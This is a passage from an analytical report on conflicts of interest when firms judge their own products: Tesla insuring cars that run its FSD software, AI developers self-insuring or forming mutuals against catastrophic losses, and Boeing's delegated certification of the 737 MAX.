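Expensive repairs explain why claims were large, but not why Tesla didn't charge enough to cover them. A car can protect its passengers well and still be very expensive to repair. The Model 3 has won five safety awards since 2020 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurance industry's research body, yet Frank notes that it costs almost twice the national average to insure. Other insurers charge enough to cover the repairs, and Tesla, which makes and repairs the cars, should know the costs better than they do.

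Tesla partly blamed growth for its net loss of $182.7 million in 2025, because it had to record commissions on new policies immediately and its running costs rose. Neither affects the loss ratio, which leaves out such costs. New customers can also be harder to price, but many of these weren't new. State National's premiums fell by $325 million in 2025 as Tesla moved customers from there to its own companies, which could account for up to 45% of those companies' growth. The gap with the industry has also stayed near 40 points for three years, according to Carrier Management (2026), which is a long time for early problems to last.

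Low selling costs are a better defence, because an insurer that spends little on finding customers can pay out more of its premiums. In the first half of 2026, Tesla's three companies spent only 11–13% of premiums on running costs other than claims handling. Tesla could therefore break even with claims and handling at about 88% of premiums. Some of the gap may be a saving passed on to customers, but low selling costs can't explain a ratio above 100%.

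Tesla may also have accepted losses on insurance to make its cars cheaper to own. Cheaper policies would help sell cars that are expensive to insure, and this motive is hard to rule out from the accounts. But Tesla called the 2025 loss ratio "higher-than-expected", which doesn't sound like a planned subsidy, and two of the three companies made an underwriting profit.

That leaves poor pricing, which fits the figures best. California, the state where Tesla can't price on its driving data, accounted for 70% of the three companies' premiums in 2025. The two companies that mostly use the data did much better that year. We would expect this if the data were valuable, but California differs in other ways too. For example, insurers there need the state's approval to raise their rates. The data clearly wasn't enough on its own, since the same two companies had loss ratios of 98.6 and 105.1 in 2024.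 All of this was before Tesla started to score FSD miles at 100, so the 2025 results can't show whether that rule is sound.

### Late payments, unanswered calls and a refused policy

In a consent order of 29 July 2026, the Texas Department of Insurance found a continuing pattern of improper claims handling at Tesla Property & Casualty. The department reviewed 39,481 claims from July 2024 to November 2025. Tesla accepted that it owed the money on about 10% of them but paid late, and on about three-quarters of those it did not pay the interest that the law requires. It also used unlicensed adjusters to assess claims. Before the investigation, Tesla had no procedures for complying with the state's rules on prompt payment.

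Tesla agreed to a $100,000 penalty, or about $25 for each late claim, and paid $117,385 in overdue interest. In mitigation, the order notes that Tesla had started selling car insurance in Texas only in March 2023. Tesla told the department that it had since introduced proper procedures and that complaints began to fall in late 2025.

California's case is more serious and still unresolved. In October 2025 the California Department of Insurance (2025) accused two Tesla companies and State National of delaying payments, ignoring customers, investigating claims inadequately and denying some without proper justification. According to legal filings reported by Carrier Management (2025), complaints against Tesla's insurance agency, which handled claims for both insurers, rose from 83 in 2022 to 1,481 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The department considered 565 of the 2025 complaints justified.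 Most of the violations were failures to answer a customer within 15 days. Tesla and State National admitted that they had misjudged how many staff they needed in 2022 and early 2023. Three people served as head of claims between April 2023 and May 2025.

The California Department of Insurance threatened Tesla with fines of up to $10,000 per wilful violation and the loss of its licences. The department's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) include no announcement of an outcome as of 13 November.

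Most of this is ordinary bad administration. Any insurer saves money by paying late or refusing valid claims, and any insurer with too few staff will leave calls unanswered, whether or not it builds cars. The customer who brought a proposed class action against the Tesla companies in 2025 was claiming for a stolen Ram van that he had leased, not a Tesla. He said that more than six months after the theft he had still received nothing.

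Evidence that Tesla's particular conflict had affected claims would be different, such as adjusters blaming drivers for crashes that the software caused, or the insurers passing up good claims against the carmaker. Neither Texas nor California accused Tesla of this, though neither state's case was about crashes involving FSD. The findings do undermine the promise of a quick settlement without an argument, because a company can have all the data from a crash and still have no one available to answer the phone.

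Tesla General applied in New York on 17 July 2026 to sell a policy that only certain Teslas would qualify for, because it relied on data sent by the car. The state rejected the application on 3 August, according to Beinsure's *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (2026). Officials cited a law that limits how insurers can tie cover to another product, and made their decision without examining the prices. They objected to linking the insurance with the car and did not address whether Tesla could judge its own software fairly. Tesla might meet the objection by offering drivers of other cars a phone app that records their driving.

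### What Tesla's own discount implies

Insurance prices might still be useful evidence about safety, because an insurer that gets them wrong loses money. Tesla's website claims that FSD is seven times safer than the average human driver, or about 85% safer. If FSD cut the collisions of a driver who scores 90 by 85%, the formula would give FSD miles a score of about 114. Tesla's insurers score those miles at 100. This implies about 35% fewer collisions than that driver would have, and no fewer than the best human driver would have under the formula. The older discount was even more conservative, at 10% or less.

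Tesla chose a much lower figure for pricing insurance than for selling software, although there are innocent reasons for a gap. The scale stops at 100, some premiums cover theft and hail, and an insurer doesn't have to pass on all its savings. The 85% figure also refers to crashes more serious than those in the formula.

The modest figure is probably closer to the truth. Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with all crashes in the national data that needed a tow truck. When a former government statistician compared only airbag crashes, Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, not ten times as Tesla then claimed. Even that comparison favors the software, because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car 12.8, drivers use FSD mostly on highways, and Tesla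 leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after the software is switched off, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. A letter published by Senator Markey's office in June 2026 asked NHTSA to examine the statistics.

### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, an American insurer that does not build cars, began in January 2026 to charge Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when FSD is on. It started in Arizona and Oregon, later added Colorado, and in October extended the discount to older Teslas, which Lemonade (2026) announced as support for a "Lite" version of FSD. Lemonade also charges a low base rate when the car isn't moving, so the total bill falls by less than half even for a driver who always uses FSD.

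Lemonade's price is independent in one important way, because Lemonade loses money if FSD miles cost more than it expects. Its co-founder, Shai Wininger, also said that Lemonade and Tesla don't pay each other, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*. A discount this large from a company with nothing to gain from FSD sales deserves more weight than Tesla's own discount.

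The data is much less independent of Tesla. Wininger said it showed that FSD made driving about twice as safe, but gave no details of what Tesla had provided. Reuters could not establish what data Lemonade had when it set the price (report carried by Carrier Management, 2026). Lemonade also depends on a connection to Tesla's systems to tell which miles a customer drove with FSD on. It will learn of crashes from its customers and the people they hit, but it needs Tesla's record of the miles to calculate a claim rate for FSD, and probably Tesla's record of whether the software was on when the car crashed.

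Even perfect data might support the discount without showing that FSD is safe. In an invented example, cars have 1 claim per million miles on highways and 4 in cities, whether or not FSD is on. Drivers do 80% of their FSD miles on highways, but only 30% of their other miles. FSD miles then produce 1.6 claims per million and the other miles 3.1. FSD looks about twice as safe, and a half-price rate for FSD miles is about right, although the software has prevented no claims. An insurer can make money at that rate without knowing why FSD miles produce fewer claims.

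Lemonade's discount is some evidence that FSD miles cost less to insure, but only weak evidence that FSD is the reason. As insurance claims accumulate, it will become clearer whether those miles do cost less. Lemonade has kept expanding the product, which suggests that early results were tolerable, although a company trying to win customers may accept losses for a while.

### Claims with the software on and off

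A better test would compare claims per mile with FSD on and off, for similar drivers on similar roads. No insurer or university appears to have published one. In July 2026, NAMIC, an American association of insurers, was still asking for credible data on how often automated cars crash, how badly, why, and what repairs cost, before its members priced automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

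Insurers can study simpler safety features by comparing claims for versions of a car with and without them. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS, 2026) reports that IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), did this for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 and found that the benefits of features such as automatic emergency braking add up. The method works well for a feature that is on nearly all the time. But FSD may be on for ten minutes of an hour's drive, so a researcher who knows that a car has it still can't tell whether the software or the person was driving when the car crashed.

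In 2018, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found that Teslas with early driver-assistance hardware had fewer claims for damage and injuries to other people. Collision claims did not change significantly, and claims for injuries to people inside the Tesla rose. HLDI's Matt Moore said that they still needed to know how many Teslas had Autopilot "and how often it is used" (Electrek, 2018). In 2024, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said that claims data showed no reduction from systems like Autopilot, while automatic emergency braking halved rear-end collisions (Claims Journal, 2024). Both findings are about older software than today's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

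Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, made for its application in Europe, gives a fairer comparison than the one on Tesla's website. It compares collision rates with FSD and with manual driving on the same class of road, and reports that FSD does as well or better. It also acknowledges that Tesla is limited in what else it can control for. But the counts come from Tesla's own fleet, and outsiders can't check them against insurance claims.

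Tesla's insurers are in the best position to do that, because they have the claims and the group knows which miles customers drove with FSD on. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret, and has pressed a regulator for secrecy too. The Dutch road regulator approved FSD in April 2026 after running its own tests, which it says did not rely on Tesla's statistics. But it won't publish how it tested the software or why it judged it safe. Tesla had been asking the regulator to keep the review confidential since late 2024, according to emails that Kirkham and Mannes (2026) obtained for *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*.

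## AI developers that carry their own risk

Tesla chose to go into insurance, but AI developers may have to insure themselves because insurers won't sell them enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had considered self-insurance, setting aside its own money for losses instead of buying cover. One of the newspaper's sources said OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer of its own.

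OpenAI was still interested in captives in June 2026, when it advertised for someone to set up its insurance department. The duties listed in *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* include leading the evaluation of captives, including where to base one and how much capital it would need. It is unclear whether OpenAI has gone any further. Some larger developers already have captives, including Google and Microsoft, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). However, a captive that covers a company's buildings doesn't necessarily cover harm done by its AI models.

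### Why insurers are pulling back

OpenAI obtained as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks with the help of the insurance broker Aon, according to Semafor, although accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to authors who had sued it over copyright. Its insurance did not cover the full payment, according to the company's October 2026 filing to investors, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

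Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it is consistent with what insurers are doing.

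More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their coming policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank study. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. A few specialist insurers cover AI, but only up to $25–50 million per customer.

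CSIS mainly blames missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safeguards they describe exist, so they can't charge careless customers more. Insurers had the same difficulty with hacking, where EconoFact notes that assessing a customer can require "intrusive access to firms' internal systems". A developer already has this information about its own models, which is the best argument for letting it carry the risk.

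In 2025 Trout found that existing insurance policies would probably cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts and copyright claims. Catastrophes are different because ordinary policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

### What a captive changes

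A captive is an insurance company owned by the company it insures. The parent pays it premiums, and the captive holds capital under a regulator's supervision and pays the claims. It can issue the proof of insurance that a customer's contract demands. It can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against the largest losses. If claims are lower than expected, the parent benefits.

*AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that AI data centres are driving rapid growth in captives, which mining and oil companies have often used. *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (International Business Times, 2026) suggests that the biggest cloud companies may start to bypass traditional insurers entirely. These captives mostly cover physical damage to the company's own property, so a company that underestimates the danger of fire loses its own building.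 But when a model does harm, many of the victims are outsiders, and their losses may exceed the company's assets.

Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing a loss of $1 billion. The expected harm is $1.1 billion a year, with $1 billion from the large loss (1% × $100 billion) and $0.1 billion from the small one (10% × $1 billion). But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion in assets, so its own expected cost is only $0.3 billion a year (1% × $20 billion, plus $0.1 billion).

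Now the developer moves 5 of its 20 in assets into a captive. If the large loss happens, the captive pays 5 and the parent pays 15. The victims still go without the other 80, because the captive was funded from the same assets.

A precaution costing 0.4 a year would halve the chance of the large loss. It would save society 0.5 but the developer only 0.1, so the developer would not buy it. If an outside insurer had enough capital to pay the full 100 and based its premiums on risk, the precaution would lower the developer's premium by 0.5 and so be worth buying. The table assumes that premiums just cover expected claims.

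| Yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Developer, with or without a captive | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Developer with full outside cover, premium based on risk | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Developer with full outside cover, premium unaffected by precautions | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The developer would not choose full cover voluntarily, because this would raise its yearly cost from 0.3 to at least 1.0. It would also struggle to find that much, since Trout estimates that commercial cover is available only up to about $20 billion. With outside cover of 20 on top of its own assets, the developer would save 0.2 by taking the precaution, but the precaution costs 0.4. Cover would have to reach 60 before the precaution paid for itself.

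A captive can still help victims in some cases. A startup that spends quickly might have nothing left when claims arrive, whereas money in a regulated captive should still be there. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer has money at stake and therefore a reason to examine the developer. The developer also has a reason to avoid the small loss of 1 without an outside insurer, because it pays all of that loss either way.

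Assets of 20 are also too low for the richest developers. In 2025 Trout listed Anthropic among the startups that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt. By October 2026 the company had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer with that much money would bear the whole loss of 100 itself, so it would have reason to buy the precaution even without an insurer. But Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, so much of the money may be gone by the time a disaster happens. The worst disasters would also cost more than any developer could pay. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, more than 100 times what Anthropic had on hand.

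### Promises to pay customers' legal costs

Developers already carry one risk for their customers. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot AI tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. The paper describes these promises as credible signals of quality, because making them would be expensive for a company that expected many claims. Smaller companies that could not make equally credible promises bought insurance instead.

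Self-insurance makes sense for AI developers because they know what data they trained their models on and can therefore estimate the chance of a copyright claim better than an insurer could. But the cost can be open-ended. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it has given indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses) with no upper limit.

Microsoft's competitors copied its promise because business customers worried about copyright and could switch providers. Strangers whom a model might injure lack that bargaining power. For many other losses, developers' contracts cap what the developer will pay. CSIS observes that this leaves the rest of the risk with the businesses that use the AI, and eventually with consumers.

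### Trout's case for a mutual

A mutual insurer is owned by the firms it covers. Trout wants the major AI developers to form one to cover catastrophes, and wants the law to push them to do so.

The 2025 paper starts from moral hazard. Insurance can only make a firm more careless if it already takes the right amount of care, but an insurer that monitors closely may improve matters overall if the firm is already too careless. Trout thinks AI developers are already too careless about catastrophes, because they are racing for market share and tend to be young, optimistic companies. They also underinvest in safety research, since each pays for its own and its competitors copy the results. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from that research whichever developer used it.

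Trout therefore proposes an insurance requirement that is "narrow, deep and restrictive". It would apply to catastrophes but not to routine harms, which customers and courts already punish fairly well. It would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and would bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. Otherwise the richest developers would probably insure themselves, and smaller competitors would have to pay exorbitant premiums or go without. A captive is also not independent enough to act as a check on its owner.

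Trout gives some evidence that the size of a risk affects whether insuring it makes firms safer. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills helped a little at best and sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills seemed to reduce harm. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals.

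The invented example helps explain why a mutual might work. Suppose five such developers, each with assets of 20, agree to share each other's large losses equally. A loss of 100 then costs each of them 20. If only one developer takes the precaution, it still saves only 0.1. But if all five take it, each saves 0.5 at a cost of 0.4. The members would gain by voting to require the precaution, and each would have a reason to check that the others complied.

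None of the developers would want to join the mutual, because large losses would cost each of them more inside it than the 0.2 a year they cost outside. The cost inside would be 1.0 a year, or 0.9 with the precaution and its cost included. Trout suggests that the government might get a mutual started by endorsing it, and notes that federal law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules. In this example, an endorsement would not be enough unless the developers wanted something else from the mutual, such as protection for the industry's reputation. If an endorsement fails, Trout's fallback is for the government to require cover and more or less force insurers to provide it together.

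A mutual can also be judgment-proof. If the possible loss were 200, five members with combined assets of 100 would reject a precaution that cost each of them 0.6, even though it would save society 1.0 per developer.

No single member would control the mutual's board, so the mutual would be more independent of each developer than a captive insurer is of its parent. But it would not be independent of the industry, because developers that all wanted to release models quickly could agree on lenient rules. A handful of rivals might also be reluctant to disclose their incidents to each other.

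Trout finished the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which did not fund it. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani has since made a similar proposal in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), arguing that a mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. A mutual might take customers from AIUC, but it would also need the kind of standards and risk models that AIUC produces, so it is hard to tell whether the company would gain or lose from one.

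### The case against relying on insurers

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers generally make their customers safer. One of their reasons, as Trout summarises it, is that an insurer may pay to work out how a customer can avoid accidents, and a rival that paid nothing may then offer the safer customer a lower premium. Insurers also underprice risks to win business, and some help customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

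Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply these doubts to AI, using insurance against hacking as their example. They think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce safety risks. Trout concedes that after a hack, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written account could be used as evidence of negligence. The company then can't learn from the incident. An AI developer with an insurer like this might write worse incident reports than one with no insurance.

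Trout proposes laws that require disclosure and a rule that makes developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent. Lawyers would then have less reason to hide the evidence. Trout credits a similar change with helping to make American factories safer. After the law made employers clearly responsible for injuries at work, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Insurers were probably not the only cause, since machinery and working practices also improved over that period.

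The evidence that insurance reduces hacking is mixed. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections, such as two-factor authentication. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. But an insurer can profit by predicting losses without preventing any, as Lemonade might with its half-price miles. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never built a way to verify what customers told them.

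If insurers can't judge individual AI systems, Trout would accept premiums based on cruder measures, such as how widely a developer deploys its models. This would make rapid expansion more expensive, but it would not reward the developer in the example for taking the precaution, which would raise the developer's costs from 1.1 to 1.5.

According to Trout, the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and a single insurer for the industry would have no competitor to undercut it. The two sides still disagree about whether any insurer could keep up with models that change every few months. To do so, an insurer would need roughly the access that METR has begun to get at Anthropic. Without it, the insurer would be like the less accurate outsider in the earlier release example.

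### What nuclear power did

When the American nuclear industry began, private insurers would not cover its power plants. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides two layers of cover. An operator buys about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If damages from an accident exceed that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the layers provide around $16 billion. No accident has been large enough to need the second layer.

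Private insurers pool the risk through American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on what it finds. The outside insurer in the example would have to do the same. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns.

The nuclear mutual protects its owners and not the public, so it is not a direct precedent for the mutual Trout wants. The second layer of the Price-Anderson Act is a closer match. Operators pay for each other's accidents, as the five developers would, so each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. But the maximum contribution is the same for a safe reactor as for a dangerous one, so the only incentive for care that the layer creates is pressure from other operators.

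Trout cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price disasters that have hardly ever happened. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. A fleet of 100 reactors would therefore have an incident every 4 years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout judges that the insurers were right to within a factor of ten and that the government was not. The insurers stood to lose money if they were too optimistic, but a reactor is also much easier to study over many years than an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

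Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have since become less than a tenth as common, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. How much they deserve is hard to know because the plants also have a federal regulator that keeps inspectors on site and can shut a reactor down. Most operators also haven't been competing to reach the market first, so they have had less to lose by sharing what went wrong.

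The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the industry has to pay. Operators have no more financial reason than a judgment-proof firm to prevent harm beyond about $16 billion. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal scheme for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. Such a scheme would make victims more likely to be paid, but it could weaken developers' motive to take care if they paid nothing for the protection or all paid the same rate. Trout expects the worst moral hazard from national compensation funds with flat charges, such as the oil spill fund that the US finances largely through a fixed tax per barrel.

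### A company that sets the standard and sells the cover

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It helps write a safety standard for AI products, arranges the audits that check products against the standard, and sells insurance to the companies that make them. Trout and colleagues describe how these roles reinforce each other. A small AI vendor needs insurance to win business customers, and it must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

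Letting an insurer decide which products pass a standard could make the standard stricter, because the insurer has to pay for the damage if it approves a dangerous product, or more lenient, because every product that passes brings in a customer. Which motive is stronger depends on who bears the loss.

Suppose an agency designs the test and sells a policy for $100,000. It keeps $20,000 as commission and passes the rest to the insurer that pays the claims. If the customer is careless and expected claims are $150,000, the insurer expects to lose $70,000, but the agency still makes $20,000. If the agency had to bear half of the insurer's loss, it would expect to lose $15,000 and would have reason to turn the customer away. AIUC's customers and insurance partners would therefore learn more about its motives from its contracts than from its standard.

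Insurers have paid for safety standards before, by funding Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical equipment, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars in crash tests. Neither body sold insurance itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed giving insurers a formal role in verifying AI developers' safety, which would raise the same question about who bears the loss.

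AIUC's founders also have ties to organisations it might have to judge or work with. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, used to be a product lead at Anthropic. Dattani was chief operating officer of METR and sat on its board when he, Trout and Kvist wrote their article. These backgrounds are useful in a field with few experts. But METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, and if AIUC ever insured either company, METR's findings could affect AIUC's premiums and potential losses.

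## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design before American airlines can use it, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking, under a system called delegated certification. Boeing still had less freedom than an AI developer has today, because the government wrote the rules and could overrule the company.

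The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. Much of what we know about how the FAA came to approve MCAS comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes many internal documents.

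### Who the representatives were

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work because the agency has too few staff to check everything itself, and because the people who know an aircraft system best usually work for its manufacturer. Regulators in other countries delegate too, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them independent consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a new system, fully in place by 2009, that gives certification authority to a company, which can appoint the people who use it. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorised representatives". It also put managers and advisers between these employees and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

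The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each FAA engineer. US proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies could face the same shortage of qualified staff.

An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know "we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of the FAA's decisions. He thought this check no longer existed. The FAA could still remove a bad representative, but it rarely did, and one case under the older system took more than three years.

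In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks (87%). Such a high share was not unusual, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and handle anything new or critical to safety itself, but it relied heavily on Boeing to point out which parts of a design were new.

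### How MCAS became more powerful

Boeing started the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was bringing out a more fuel-efficient rival. It didn't think it had time to design a new plane, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward to make them fit. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up, and the control column no longer resisted the pilot's pull as smoothly as FAA rules required. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

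At first MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane also handled badly near a stall (a loss of lift) at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air.

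Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

The amount of protection a system needs depends on how the manufacturer classifies its failure. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure, which makes the crew's job harder but leaves them able to cope, up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a "catastrophic" failure no more than about once in a billion hours, and requires that no single fault can cause one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

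If 400 planes each flew eight hours a day, the limit for major failures would allow about one a month across the fleet, and the limit for catastrophic failures about one every 850 years.

Boeing's choice of category depended on how fast it expected pilots to react. It had observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but in November 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". One test doesn't prove that many pilots would react that slowly, but even a small share could be too many. If one crew in 100 did, a failure that occurred once in 100,000 hours would destroy a plane once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times as often as the rules allow.

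### What Boeing's representatives knew

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Boeing records the slow simulator test. Several representatives later know about it. | Boeing never passes on the result. |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. A representative approves. | Boeing's early briefings present MCAS as a change to speed trim. |
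| December 2015 | A representative asks whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS. | Boeing does not pass on the question. |
| 30 March 2016 | Leaders of the MAX programme approve the more powerful MCAS. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asks the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The office responsible for pilot training agrees, unaware of the redesign. |
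| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative questions whether pilots could counter repeated activations. | Boeing does not pass on the concern. |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits two safety analyses that cover MCAS. | The FAA, which had kept approval of both for itself, delegates it to Boeing. |

Boeing's representatives noticed the right problems with MCAS, but the FAA got little benefit from their inside knowledge because no rule required them to report a concern that their colleagues had explained away. Boeing reviewed a concern that MCAS could activate repeatedly, decided there was "No real requirement violation", and made minor adjustments. When an adviser to the representatives asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor data was faulty, a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

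How far Boeing hid MCAS is disputed. Minutes of the 2013 discussion record a warning that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". One of the main goals of the MAX programme was to avoid simulator training for pilots of the previous 737. Boeing replied in 2020 that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new. The House committee accepts this, and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim, but found it hard to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate or just poor judgment.

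The FAA also failed to use what it knew. Its test pilots learned about the 2016 redesign from taking part in the test flights, but they didn't tell other offices. The office overseeing Boeing found out only after the Lion Air crash, because Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans. In a draft review after that crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of FAA rules.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training office about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. Prosecutors deferred the case, as they did with Cruise, and Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and about $2.3 billion in compensation to airlines and victims' families. In 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person tried. The admission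 concerns pilots who dealt with the FAA about training, so it does not settle whether any of the representatives who certified aircraft for the FAA acted dishonestly.

### Pressure on both sides

Boeing was supposed to let its representatives work without interference. In its own survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The figures don't show how often pressure changed a decision.

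In enforcement cases against Boeing, the FAA had already found representatives acting for the company when they were supposed to be acting for the FAA. Boeing paid $12 million to settle these and other cases in a deal that took effect in January 2016. The deal also required the heads of Boeing's certification unit to stop advocating for the company. In November 2018, the FAA opened another case about undue pressure.

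FAA employees felt pressure too. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 of them (25%) responded. Of those, 43% thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, but even if everyone who didn't respond thought the delegation was appropriate, about 11% of the organisation would still disagree. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

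Boeing removed a copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts feared a fuel tank fire. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. The managers may have been right about the engineering, but one FAA official thought Boeing had built the wings early to make refusal too expensive. Government officials made the decision, but they still faced pressure to protect Boeing's delivery schedule.

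### How much credit delegation deserves

The FAA's defenders could point out that U.S. airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. The FAA's acting head cited this record to foreign regulators in May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash.

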